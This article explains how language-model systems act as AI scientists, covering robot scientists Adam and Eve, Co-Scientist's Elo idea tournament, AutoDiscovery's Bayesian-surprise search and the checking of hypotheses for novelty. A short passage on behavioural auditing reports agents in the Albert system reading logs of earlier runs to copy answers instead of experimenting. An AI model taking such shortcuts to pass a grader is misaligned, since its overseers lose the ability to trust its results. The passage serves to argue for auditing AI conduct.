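# Language models as AI scientists: generating hypotheses, designing experiments and the case for behavioural auditing

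## What it means for a language model to work as a scientist

An AI scientist is a computer system that carries out several steps of scientific research, such as proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting results. Most recent ones run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and write by predicting what comes next. Attempts to automate research go back to the 1960s, when the Stanford program DENDRAL inferred chemical structures from instrument data. Language models widened the range of tasks that one system can do, because the same model can summarise papers in one field, write analysis code for another and send instructions to laboratory equipment.

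Researchers disagree about how much a system must do to count as an AI scientist. Ross King, whose group built the first robot scientists, takes a strict view. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of system. Assistants help with single tasks under close human direction, agentic systems plan and run longer pieces of computational work, and self-driving laboratories choose and run physical experiments within a fixed domain. AI Scientists also form hypotheses and revise them when results come in. By that standard, a program that writes a research paper does not necessarily qualify. Common usage is looser and covers any language-model system that links several steps of the research process.

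### The steps of research

The work divides into six steps. Reading means finding the relevant papers and extracting what they report. Many systems retrieve passages from a document collection and place them in the model's input, because a model that writes from memory can invent references. King points out that even then, a system may cite a real paper but misstate its conclusion. Proposing means stating a hypothesis, a claim that would explain some observation and that an experiment could contradict. Designing means choosing an experiment whose outcome would depend on whether the hypothesis or a rival is true. Executing means running that experiment, using computer code, a robot or a person at a laboratory bench. Interpreting means analysing the data and deciding how they bear on the hypothesis; an analysis can be mathematically correct and still answer the wrong question. Writing comes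 last, and its particular danger is that smooth prose can make a finding sound more certain than it is.

Few systems do all of this without help. King grades autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 1, a system performs one bounded task, such as analysing a dataset. At level 2, it joins several tasks and may propose experiments, but people select among them, carry information between stages and approve the plans. At level 3, it chooses and runs experiments by itself to answer a question that people have set. Level 4 covers a whole research programme, and at level 5 a system would pick important problems and invent new methods without human direction. The scale measures only how much people intervene, so a higher level does not imply more important or more accurate work.

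### Agents, multi-agent systems and closed loops

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as search, code or laboratory equipment. It depends on a surrounding program to turn some of its text into commands. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in ChemCrow, a chemistry agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The model writes a thought about the state of the task, then the name of a tool and the input for it. Text generation pauses while the program runs the tool and adds the output to the text as an observation. The model then continues writing, and the cycle repeats until it writes a final answer.

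A multi-agent system divides the work among agents with different roles, though the agents may all run on the same model. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) describe a simple example called Albert in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* They built it at ARIA, a British research funding agency. An Explorer takes first measurements. A Theorist reads the notes so far and writes several rival hypotheses, each with an experiment. A Director picks one to test, and a Technician runs the test without changing the plan. A Chronicler condenses old records when they grow too long for the model to read at once. This division makes failures easier to trace because a poor hypothesis and a badly run test appear at different points in the log.

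Albert works in simulated worlds whose natural laws differ from those on Earth, so a model cannot succeed by recalling textbook facts. Each world has around five hidden rules. With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five in the chemistry world. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither GPT-5.5 nor Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three. These are the best results from three runs, and the scoring does not penalise false rules, so a model that proposes three real rules and two false ones scores the same as one that proposes only the three real ones.

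Albert runs in a closed loop, meaning that the result of one experiment shapes the next hypothesis without a person redesigning the work. This is easy in simulation, but in biomedical research, *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as "still often anecdotal", even though laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI scientists.

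### From Adam and Eve to language models

Adam, a laboratory robot, was the first machine to make new discoveries in a closed loop of physical experiments, and it contained no language model. King's group commissioned it at the end of 2005 to study baker's yeast. Its task was to find the unidentified genes for known yeast enzymes.

*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes the procedure used by the robot Adam. Its software modelled yeast metabolism as logical statements. For each enzyme without a known gene, it looked up genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms and searched the yeast genome for the most similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis that the yeast gene encodes that enzyme. From the hypothesis and the metabolic model, the software deduced that a strain lacking the gene should grow differently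 when given a certain nutrient. The robot then prepared the strain with and without the nutrient, alongside normal yeast for comparison, and instruments tracked growth, typically for four days.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. King and colleagues reported the results in *The Automation of Science* (2009), after checking some of the conclusions with manual experiments. Adam worked in a narrow domain, but because it used logic, every hypothesis followed from stated facts and rules, and it could record the whole chain of reasoning. Language models lack this advantage, because although they can propose a hypothesis about almost anything, their text may sound plausible without following from any facts or rules.

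Eve, Adam's successor, searched for drugs. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes a machine that screened part of a compound library, retested the hits and then fitted a regression model linking chemical structure to activity. To choose the next 64 compounds, the software favoured high predicted activity combined with high uncertainty, so that each batch would both use what the model had learned and add to it. Eve's validated discovery was that TNP-470, a compound that researchers had investigated against cancer, blocks an enzyme of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*. Eve made this discovery with its simpler screening and retesting modes, without the learning cycle. In follow-up tests, the parasite's enzyme was about 1,000 times more sensitive to the compound than the human version. King treats Adam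 as the ancestor of AI scientists and Eve as the ancestor of self-driving laboratories.

Language models began to direct laboratory equipment in 2023. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) let GPT-4 search the web, run code, consult technical documentation and start experiments. They asked this system, Coscientist, to carry out two well-known reactions that join carbon fragments, using a robot that dispenses liquids. Coscientist looked up the reactions, picked suitable reagents, calculated the volumes and wrote the control program. The first version of the program contained a wrong command for the heating module, which was released after GPT-4's training data ended. Coscientist consulted the documentation, corrected the program and ran it. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions. Instruments detected the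 expected products of both reactions.

ChemCrow, from the same year, had 18 tools and access to a synthesis robot at IBM. It made an insect repellent and three known catalysts. Bran and colleagues acknowledge that a person using the same tools one at a time would probably have got the same result. In a more original task, ChemCrow worked with a person's guidance and suggested a new light-absorbing molecule, whose absorption peaked at 336 nanometres instead of the target 369.

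Later systems aimed at new findings. The AI Scientist (2024) automates machine learning research from the idea to the manuscript. Co-Scientist, which is separate from the chemistry agent of nearly the same name, uses Google's Gemini models to generate and rank biomedical hypotheses. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) notes that Co-Scientist's laboratory tests take place outside the system. Robin searches the literature, proposes experiments and analyses the resulting data. *Nature* published the Co-Scientist and Robin papers on 19 May 2026, according to Nature Asia.

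### Three claims that need separate evidence

Accounts of such systems often combine three claims: that the proposal was good, that the system carried out the experiment, and that further evidence confirmed the result. ChemCrow's insect repellent is good evidence that the system carried out the experiment but little evidence that the proposal was good, because chemists already knew the compound. Robin is nearly the opposite case. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang et al., 2025) reports that the system proposed ripasudil, an existing drug, for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. The paper calls the approach "semi-autonomous" because Robin automates the intellectual steps but has no fully automated means of running physical experiments.

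A system can also run an experiment without running it properly. In one of Coscientist's trials, a remote laboratory successfully executed the system's code on a caffeine sample, but the instrument injected an air bubble along with the liquid. The trial would count as a success if judged only by its completed commands. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose counting attempted experiments, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately. They examine whether the experiment that took place was the one intended, whether its result changed a belief or the choice of the next experiment, and whether the record supports the claim.

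A valid experiment can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Adam concluded that a gene called YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase, and growth tests with 11 nutrients supported this. But Sparkes and colleagues later acknowledged that the gene also helps regulate metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model of yeast did not include this kind of regulation, so the software could not take that explanation into account. More tests of the same design would not have exposed the error. Medical proposals need even more testing, and any treatment that Co-Scientist or Robin suggests would have to go through preclinical tests and clinical trials.

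The same caution applies within a single result. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, warn that the best-checked part of a system's output can make the rest seem more trustworthy than it is. Their examples include agents that schedule telescope observations. Follow-up observations test the agent's choice of where to point the telescope, but nothing in the loop tests its interpretation of a spectrum.

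### Cheap and costly checks

Good evidence is much easier to get in some fields than in others, and it is easiest to get in mathematics. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules, so persuasive writing cannot affect the result. In 2026 AI systems solved major open problems in mathematics, and according to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), automatic checking in languages like Lean has removed a critical bottleneck by making validation much easier. The program cannot check whether the formal statement matches the conjecture that mathematicians had in mind.

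Ding and colleagues rank the available checks by how hard they are for the system under test to influence. Proof assistants come first, followed by executable tests and then by physical measurements and simulators. A lower group consists of citations of sources, learned scoring models, expert judgement and agreement among agents, in that order, with the model's own opinion last. The exact order is open to dispute because it puts human experts below learned scoring models, which a system can learn to game. The broad division between the two groups is more convincing, since a measurement can contradict a model that is confident and wrong, while a second opinion from the same model may repeat the mistake.

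Biology depends heavily on physical measurement, and Eve's figures give an idea of the cost. Each of its assays, which test whether a compound has the desired effect, took about one person-month and $15,000 to engineer. Williams and colleagues present this as a large saving over standard methods. Once the assay existed, Eve could screen more than 10,000 compounds a day. This works well for running the same test on thousands of compounds, but a language model can propose many different mechanisms in an afternoon, and each may need its own assay. Screening results are also noisy. Few compounds in a library work, so many apparent hits are false, and confirming the real ones takes slower and more expensive experiments.

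*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) identifies wet-lab tests, meaning physical experiments on cells, molecules or organisms, as the main bottleneck in biological discovery. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026) argues that the difficulty is choosing which experiments to run, because language models will produce more candidate experiments than a laboratory can run.

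When ideas come faster than they can be tested, another language model can judge them instead, but ChemCrow's evaluation shows the risk. Four expert chemists and a language model acting as a teacher compared ChemCrow's answers with those of GPT-4 working without tools. The chemists preferred ChemCrow for its accuracy, while the model preferred GPT-4, whose answers were fluent and looked complete but contained invented facts. Bran and colleagues' explanation is that a model that doesn't know enough to answer a question also doesn't know enough to grade the answer. Stronger models than those tested in 2023 may judge better, but the same explanation would apply wherever they lack the relevant knowledge.

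Another response is to extend formal checking beyond mathematics. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) describes a system in which the AI lists every assumption that the researcher did not supply, the researcher approves or rejects each one, and Lean checks the reasoning that follows. People then don't have to redo the whole argument. Experiments are still needed to test whether an approved assumption holds in a living cell.

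### Auditing conduct as well as results

A behavioural audit systematically tests what a model does in many chosen situations to find dishonest, unsafe or unauthorised conduct. The auditor examines the model's actions, including its commands and intermediate steps as well as its final answers.

Checking a research result can show whether a claim is true, but not how the model reached it. In early runs of Albert, agents could see the logs of previous attempts, and some tried to read them instead of working out the rules by experiment. A theory copied from an old log could be entirely correct, and a grader comparing it with the hidden rules would give it full marks. Only the record of the agent's actions would show that the agent had copied it. Rowstron and Chadha do not consider this moral cheating, since old logs are relevant evidence to an agent trying to solve a problem, but they now isolate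 the runs from one another. Conversely, no audit of Adam's conduct would have caught its wrong conclusion about YIL033C, because Adam had followed its procedure exactly.

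## Generating and ranking hypotheses

A language model can write a hypothesis in seconds, so the harder part is choosing which hypotheses to keep. Google's Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses by having language models compare them in pairs and argue over which is better. AutoDiscovery, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), immediately tests each hypothesis on an existing dataset, then follows up the results that most change a language model's estimate of how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

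### How Co-Scientist develops an idea

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a goal in ordinary language, which can be anything from a single sentence to a long document accompanied by hundreds of papers. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) follows one goal through the system. The goal is to explain how a chemical change to the nuclear pore, the gateway between a cell's nucleus and the rest of the cell, might cause amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control muscles. Co-Scientist turns the goal into a short plan that lists preferences, constraints and desired attributes, which in this example are novelty and feasibility. Later steps use the same plan to review and rank ideas, so a requirement that the scientist forgets to mention may go unchecked.

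A Supervisor agent then assigns tasks to six specialised agents, which all run on Gemini 2.0 with different instructions. They work in parallel and in no fixed order. The Supervisor tracks how many hypotheses await review and whether new ideas are doing better than revised ones, and it shifts computation accordingly.

The Generation agent writes the first hypotheses. It searches the web for papers, summarises them and builds on the summary. It can also simulate a debate between experts who propose three hypotheses, criticise them and settle on a refined version, usually within three to five turns. For ALS, it proposed that stress on the cell modifies two proteins of the nuclear pore, which then trap another protein, TDP-43, and disrupt transport in and out of the nucleus.

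Each hypothesis goes to the Reflection agent, which acts as a peer reviewer. A quick review without web search discards ideas that are plainly flawed or already known. The remaining ideas get a full review with a literature search. A deeper review checks each of a hypothesis's assumptions separately, then assesses whether any false assumption is essential to the idea or could be repaired. In the ALS case, the reviews noted that researchers had already linked TDP-43 and faulty nuclear transport to the disease, but judged the proposed trigger to be new. They also criticised the hypothesis for not explaining why the damage would fall mainly on motor neurons. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), which describes a later version of the system, reports that this kind of checking takes up most of the system's computation. The later version can also consult databases of proteins and drug-like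 compounds.

The Ranking agent receives the hypotheses with their reviews and compares the hypotheses in pairs. The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, so the system can remove duplicates and compare related ones.

The Evolution agent tries to improve the top-ranked hypotheses. It may combine two of them, simplify one to make it easier to test, fill a gap from the literature or deliberately write a hypothesis unlike the current top ones. Each revision enters the ranking as a new hypothesis and never overwrites an existing one, so a bad revision cannot replace a good original.

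Finally, the Meta-review agent reads the reviews and debates and summarises recurring criticisms. The system adds this summary to the other agents' instructions for the next round. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of drugs for ALS, which have to pass from the blood into the brain. If nine reviews in ten mention that a candidate cannot do this, the summary should ensure that every later review includes the check. The underlying model does not change, so all the improvement within a run comes from better instructions and more attempts. The Meta-review agent also writes the scientist an overview of the leading ideas, with suggested experiments.

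Scientists can intervene throughout by revising the goal, reviewing hypotheses, restricting the search to certain papers or entering their own hypotheses, which then compete with the others. They also decide what to test in the laboratory. In the leukaemia and liver studies, experts picked candidates from Co-Scientist's ranked lists, so the results depend on their judgement as well as the ranking.

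### The idea tournament

Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses in an idea tournament, in which a model compares two hypotheses at a time and the winner takes rating points from the loser. The points follow the Elo system, first used in chess. Each new hypothesis starts at 1200. Before a match between hypotheses A and B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the current ratings. The expected score can be read as A's chance of winning. After the match, A's new rating is

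R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating.

Suppose an idea rated 1200 is compared with one rated 1400. The 200-point difference gives an exponent of 0.5, and 10^0.5 is about 3.16, so the lower-rated idea's expected score is 1/4.16, or 0.24. If it wins and K is 32, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, and the higher-rated idea loses the same number. If the higher-rated idea wins, it gains only about 8 points and the other loses 8, because that result was already the more likely one given their ratings.

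The winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so the average rating stays at 1200 however good or bad the ideas are. A rating of 1500 means that an idea has beaten its rivals, which it can do even if all the ideas are poor.

In matches for top-ranked hypotheses, the model simulates a panel of experts who debate the two ideas over several turns before choosing one. Lower-ranked hypotheses get a single quick comparison to save computation. The judge's prompt includes earlier reviews of both ideas, with instructions to ignore any numerical scores because two reviewers may use the same scale differently. Comparing ideas in pairs avoids that problem. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) describes another multi-agent system for research ideas that uses pairwise comparison. It cites earlier findings that model judges agree better with people when they compare two texts than when they assign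 scores.

### Evidence for the ratings

Gottweis and colleagues tested whether higher-rated answers were more likely to be correct, using the hardest part of GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote in biology, physics and chemistry. They gave each question to Co-Scientist as a research goal, grouped the responses by Elo rating in steps of 50 points and calculated the share of correct answers in each group. Accuracy tended to rise with the rating, and the top-rated response was correct for 78.4% of questions. Easy questions might have produced both high ratings and correct answers, so the team also measured each question's difficulty by having Gemini 2.0 answer it 32 times on its own.

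They then tested whether more computation produces higher ratings. For 203 research goals, most of them biomedical, they divided the hypotheses from each run into ten groups, from earliest to latest. The best rating and the average of the top ten both rose over time. On 15 difficult goals from seven biomedical experts, Co-Scientist eventually outranked five other language models and the experts' own best guesses, and its ratings were still rising when the runs ended. Two of the other models, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were competitive while using far less computation.

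The GPQA result is the stronger evidence because responses are scored against an answer key. But a model can sometimes recognise the right answer to an exam question because it has learned the relevant facts. Nobody yet knows the facts that would settle a new hypothesis, so accuracy on GPQA may overstate how well the same model ranks new ideas.

The rising ratings aren't based on known correct answers. Gemini writes the hypotheses, reviews them and picks the winners, so the trend shows that Gemini rates the later ideas higher. Those ideas may well be better, but the Meta-review agent also passes the judges' recurring criticisms back to the agents that write the ideas, so a hypothesis could win matches by avoiding those criticisms without being more likely to be true. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the rating may favour attributes that don't match scientists' preferences or accuracy.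 They also tried other judges on 11 of the goals. Three of four models, including two from OpenAI, ranked Co-Scientist's output first, as did the experts who had set the goals. This makes it less likely that the ratings rose because of a preference peculiar to Gemini, though models from different companies may share preferences.

### How far to trust a model as judge

A model judge's verdict on two ideas can depend on which comes first. *Ideation Arena* (2026) reran 500 comparisons for each of 11 judges with the two ideas swapped. Ten of the judges kept the same overall verdict between 70.6% and 92.5% of the time, and the eleventh, GPT-4o, did so only 45% of the time. *Distill, Debate, Discover* runs every comparison in both orders to address this. Co-Scientist relies on longer debates to reduce the effect, but it holds these only for the top-ranked ideas.

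Model judges often agree with human experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas from 12 fields without knowing which system had written them. The average correlation between experts was 0.57, and the correlation between the experts and GPT-6 Astra was 0.59. The model matched the experts' level of agreement on every quality except soundness. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found that a model judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time on pairs of AI-written research reports, while two experts agreed 58% of the time. But there were only ten pairs, and the experts' 58% is not far above the 50% expected by chance, which makes it a low standard for the model to match.

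Agreement also varies by field. *Before the Action* (2026) compared a model judge with experts on 1,500 pairs of hypotheses and used both sets of verdicts to rank the systems. The two rankings were almost identical overall, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In biomedical science, where Google has mainly tested Co-Scientist, tau fell to 0.53. Errors about single hypotheses can cancel out in these rankings of whole systems, but not when a scientist is choosing one idea to test. In a much smaller comparison of 15 examples, *HypER* (2025) found almost no relation between expert and model rankings of feasibility. It suggests that models may reward fluent writing over scientific plausibility.

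Hypotheses can also be scored by what they predict. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) took causal mechanisms from published papers and used them to generate outcomes for real datasets from other sources. An AI agent analyses part of the resulting data and writes a hypothesis in ordinary language. A separate model, which sees neither the data nor the answers, infers from the hypothesis whether an outcome should rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changes. A program then compares these predictions with what the true mechanism produces, so a hypothesis gets no credit for being persuasive if its predictions are wrong. The systems they tested scored well below the true mechanisms. Because the method needs a known mechanism, it can test an AI scientist in advance but cannot rank its ideas about an open question.

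### Searching for surprise

AutoDiscovery starts from a dataset that the user supplies and needs no research question. One agent proposes an analysis, and another states a hypothesis about the result. Other agents write and run the code, correct errors, interpret the output and check that the analysis followed the plan. The system can therefore test each hypothesis as soon as it proposes it, which Co-Scientist cannot do when the test requires an experiment on living cells.

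Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, rank the results by Bayesian surprise, a measure of how much evidence changes an observer's beliefs. Here the observer is a language model, and its "belief" is simply how often it answers "true". The system asks the model about the hypothesis many times, 30 in the main experiments, before it sees the results, and then asks again with the results in view. Each set of answers contributes to a probability distribution over θ, the chance that the data support the hypothesis. The distribution before the results is the prior, and the one after them is the posterior. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

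BS = D_KL(P(θ | results) ‖ P(θ)) = ∫ P(θ | results) ln[P(θ | results) / P(θ)] dθ

If the model answers "true" k times out of n before seeing the results, the prior is a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an uncertain probability, with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. The posterior also includes the answers the model gives after seeing the results. Suppose the model answers "true" 9 times out of 30 before the results and 27 times out of 30 afterwards. The prior is Beta(10, 22), with a mean of 0.31, and the posterior is Beta(37, 25), with a mean of 0.60. The surprise is about 5.5 in natural-logarithm units. AutoDiscovery originally counted a result as surprising only if the mean crossed 0.5, as it does here, which meant that the model's rating of the hypothesis had changed from probably false to probably true or the reverse.

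The posterior combines both sets of answers because a model tends to drop its earlier view when it reads new evidence. GPT-4o began with a belief of 0.96 that health strongly predicts lifespan. After it read 25 statements for and 25 against, its answers averaged 0.51, as if it had no prior belief. Combining both sets gave 0.74.

In February 2026 the team simplified the method. The system now uses the change in the mean belief instead of the divergence, and the model chooses among five answers from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because yes-or-no answers had made moderate beliefs look stronger than they were. Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026) gives an example from breast cancer data. The hypothesis was that mutations in the genes PIK3CA and TP53 occur in the same tumour less often than chance would predict, and the model's belief in it rose from 0.50 to 0.82.

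To decide where to look next, AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, in which each new one builds on the findings along its branch. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs. Each hypothesis H gets a score:

(surprises found in H's branch) / N(H) + C√(2 ln N(parent) / N(H))

N counts how often the search has visited a point in the tree. The first term favours branches that have already produced surprises, the second favours branches the search has visited less often, and the constant C sets the balance between them. Across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses for each, this search found 5% to 29% more surprising results than simpler strategies.

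### When surprise misleads

A result can surprise a model just because the model doesn't know much about the subject. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by showing the hypotheses to people with advanced degrees, and found that 67% of the results that surprised the model, as measured by its change in belief, also surprised them. The figure was 11% when the search instead followed the model's direct answer to whether a hypothesis was surprising, so the measured change in belief is the better guide. The 67% is weaker evidence than it sounds because the participants came from an online recruitment platform, their degrees were in technical subjects while many datasets concerned economics or behaviour, and they typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. A specialist might have found fewer of the results surprising.

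The original method also rewarded the same discovery several times. It measured each prior as if the search had found nothing so far, so a hypothesis that followed from an earlier finding could still register as a surprise. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), experts judged that earlier findings already pointed to 13 of 44 surprising results in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science. When the team showed related earlier findings to the model before measuring its prior, the number of surprises fell by about 37%.

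Using this corrected measure as the reward did not improve the search. The system still picked at random from the hypotheses it had already written for each branch, so the team had to change that step too. The new version discarded candidates that earlier findings had already made much more or less believable, and chose those least similar to what the system had tested. Together, the two changes raised the number of lasting surprises by about 31%.

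If a system tests 500 hypotheses on one dataset at the usual 5% significance level, about 25 will appear to succeed by chance even if none is true, and a search that favours surprising results will tend to rank those highly. A programming error can also make a false hypothesis appear to succeed and rank highly. Annotators judged 98% of the analyses in one dataset to be faithful to their plans, but they were members of the research team.

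The remedy is to test the finding on new data. For example, AutoDiscovery analysed a public cancer dataset and found more immune activity than expected in invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer that doctors had thought provokes little immune response. Ai2 (2026) reports that researchers then saw the same pattern in a separate group of patients and found immune cells around the tumours in laboratory samples.

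### Choices for the user

A user first has to decide how much literature to supply. Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so it may miss important work behind paywalls, and its sources include few failed experiments because journals seldom publish them. A laboratory can fill both gaps from its own files. But more text does not always help. In the follow-up study of AutoDiscovery, showing the model the 25 most relevant earlier findings worked slightly better than showing it all of them, which used more than eight times as much text. Those were the system's own findings rather than published papers, but the result is a reason to select material by relevance.

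Both systems build on ideas that are already doing well, so keeping new hypotheses varied takes some effort. The ten highest-rated hypotheses in a Co-Scientist tournament could be ten versions of one idea. Taking the best hypothesis from each cluster that the Proximity agent finds gives a wider choice than taking the top ten. Users can also enter their own ideas. AutoDiscovery now tries eight starting hypotheses before it favours any branch, and researchers can supply some of them.

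The ratings are a poor guide to how much computation to use, since they may keep rising as long as the judging model is biased towards newer ideas. For AutoDiscovery, Ai2 recommends a trial of fewer than ten hypotheses, then 50 to 100 for a thorough analysis, with a limit of 500. In one test, 100 hypotheses took about eight hours when run one at a time, and 500 took roughly as long when run five at a time. But a longer search also produces more chance findings, so it is better to use some of the computation to check the top-ranked hypotheses. This can be done by repeating close comparisons in both orders with a different company's model, or by holding back some of the data at the start and testing the most surprising results on it.

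## Checking whether a hypothesis is new

A hypothesis that wins a tournament may still be an old idea, and "new" can mean several things. A hypothesis is new to the model if neither its training data nor its input contained it, new to the published record if no paper, patent or public database describes it, and new to everyone if nobody has had the idea before, published or not. A model can work out for itself an idea that appeared in a journal 20 years ago, which is evidence of ability but adds nothing to science. It can also copy an idea that a scientist once typed into a chat window and never published, and a literature search would not detect the copying.

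Copying of this kind is an example of data leakage, in which information about the answer reaches a model through its training data, its prompt or the data used to test it. Leakage makes a system look more inventive than it is, and outsiders can rarely rule it out because companies seldom publish their training data. This matters to anyone judging what the system can do. An old idea is also a problem for anyone applying for a patent or paying for an experiment that somebody else has already run, though a laboratory that only wants a working treatment may not mind.

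### Literature search as a filter

Most systems check novelty by searching for similar papers. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, describe a typical filter, which Si and colleagues built in 2024 for a program that writes research proposals. A language model reads a proposal and writes a query for Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. The model uses the results to write the next query and stops after ten rounds or 100 papers. It then scores the papers for relevance, keeps the ten closest and compares each with the proposal. If it judges any of them substantially similar to the proposal, the program discards the proposal. The AI Scientist uses the same type of filter.

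This filter discarded only about 1% of proposals. Either nearly all of them were new or the filter missed most of the old ones. To test such filters, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 papers as new proposals. Models were fairly good at recognising a copied idea but much worse at finding the paper it came from. When shown both the proposal and its source, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the match 88.8% of the time and GPT-4o 89.0%. When they had to find the source through Semantic Scholar, the figures fell to 51.3% and 68.5%. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so the results don't show how often a filter would reject an original idea by mistake.

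Two other tools did worse. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, a search system with 45 million open-access papers, found none of the sources in a sample of 36.

Many of these misses happen because the same method is described in different words. A search engine looks for shared words or a similar overall subject, and two descriptions of one method may have neither in common. One of the example proposals that Si and colleagues published builds a "resonance graph" to estimate how certain a language model is of its answer. An earlier paper by Lin and colleagues does the same with a "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected. The steps of the two methods match one to one, and Lin and colleagues agreed that they do.

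A search also can't find work that isn't public. A paper may spend months in review, and patent applications usually stay confidential for 18 months. Other findings remain in dissertation drafts, laboratory notebooks and private messages, some permanently.

### Proposals that experts traced to existing work

Gupta and Pruthi also asked 13 researchers in natural language processing to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 36 of these as new proposals on topics the researchers knew well. The others were four published examples from Si and colleagues and ten papers by The AI Scientist.

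Earlier studies had asked experts to rate how novel a proposal seemed, and experts in the study by Si and colleagues rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi instead told their experts to assume that each document was plagiarised and to search for the source. The experts scored similarity from 1 to 5, where 1 meant completely original, 4 meant that a large part of the method combined two or three earlier papers, and 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors to check every score of 4 or 5.

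Source authors confirmed that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) deserved a 4 or 5. Another six had the same scores, but their source authors could not be reached. Including them raises the share to 36%. Only two documents scored 1, and the remaining 30 had slight or partial overlap with earlier work. The 14 documents that developers had chosen to show the public did no better than the 36 new proposals, with five having a confirmed source compared with seven of the new proposals.

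The experts were told to look for plagiarism, which may have led them to see too much of it, and in four cases the source authors lowered a score by two points or more. The confirmed figure already includes these corrections. The experts also had limited time and may have missed other sources, so Gupta and Pruthi think the true share is probably higher. More seriously, nobody examined human proposals in the same way. Doctoral students also repeat earlier work, so the 24% does not show that models do so more often than people. The study used a small sample from one field and a model from 2024, so the figure is a poor estimate for current systems.

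The study also can't show that the model copied. The experts considered only papers from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training cutoff in April 2024, so the model could have seen each source, but it might also have arrived at an obvious method independently. Either way, the idea had already been published. In informal trials, asking the model to cite its sources did not solve the problem, because it mostly cited a few well-known papers.

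The AI proposals were also less varied than human work. For each topic, Gupta and Pruthi measured how much the titles of about 100 AI proposals differed in meaning from one another, and did the same for 100 human papers. The AI titles were on average only 76% as spread out. If many laboratories use the same model, they may get the same "new" idea at about the same time, before any of them has published it.

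### The gene-transfer test

Literature searches miss unpublished results, but these results are useful for testing an AI scientist. In a recapitulation test, researchers ask a system a question whose answer they have found but not yet published. They can check the system's answer without running another experiment, and the result itself should not be in the training data.

The best-known example comes from Imperial College London, where José Penadés, Tiago Dias da Costa and their colleagues study pieces of DNA that sit in bacterial chromosomes and spread between bacteria. The pieces travel in particles like those of a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. A phage normally uses its tail to attach to a bacterium and inject its DNA. These pieces encode their own protein shell but no tail, yet closely related copies appear in several species of bacteria. The team found that the shells attach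 to tails from different phages, which lets the DNA enter different species.

Google asked Co-Scientist to explain the same puzzle, and the system's main hypothesis was that the elements use the tails of various phages. Dias da Costa called this "a mirror of the experimental results" that had taken the team several years, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses*. The team had held back its results because a patent was pending. Horizons reports that Co-Scientist received only the research question, the introduction and the list of references, and concludes that the system could not have had access to the findings.

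But the team had already published part of the answer. It wrote in the title of its 2023 *Cell Host & Microbe* paper that this family of elements "only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". The team had thought that an element could take tails only from a phage in the same cell, but later discovered that the shells could also pick up loose tails outside it. *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that Co-Scientist had been given the 2023 paper. Penadés told the magazine that everything was already published in separate pieces and the system had put them together.

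On a favourable reading, this is what a good collaborator does. The team had the same papers but had not drawn the conclusion, perhaps because they took the limit to a single cell for granted. Maria Liakata, who studies natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons she was not surprised that an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge.

A more sceptical reading is that little remained to be found. If an element is known to steal tails and also appears in many species, an obvious guess is that it steals tails from phages that infect those species. The people who supplied the background also knew the answer, so they may have included the facts that mattered and left out the dead ends. The team had already chosen the right question and the right papers, which is a large part of research. Most of the team's years went into experiments, which Co-Scientist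 did not do, so it is unfair to compare its speed with theirs.

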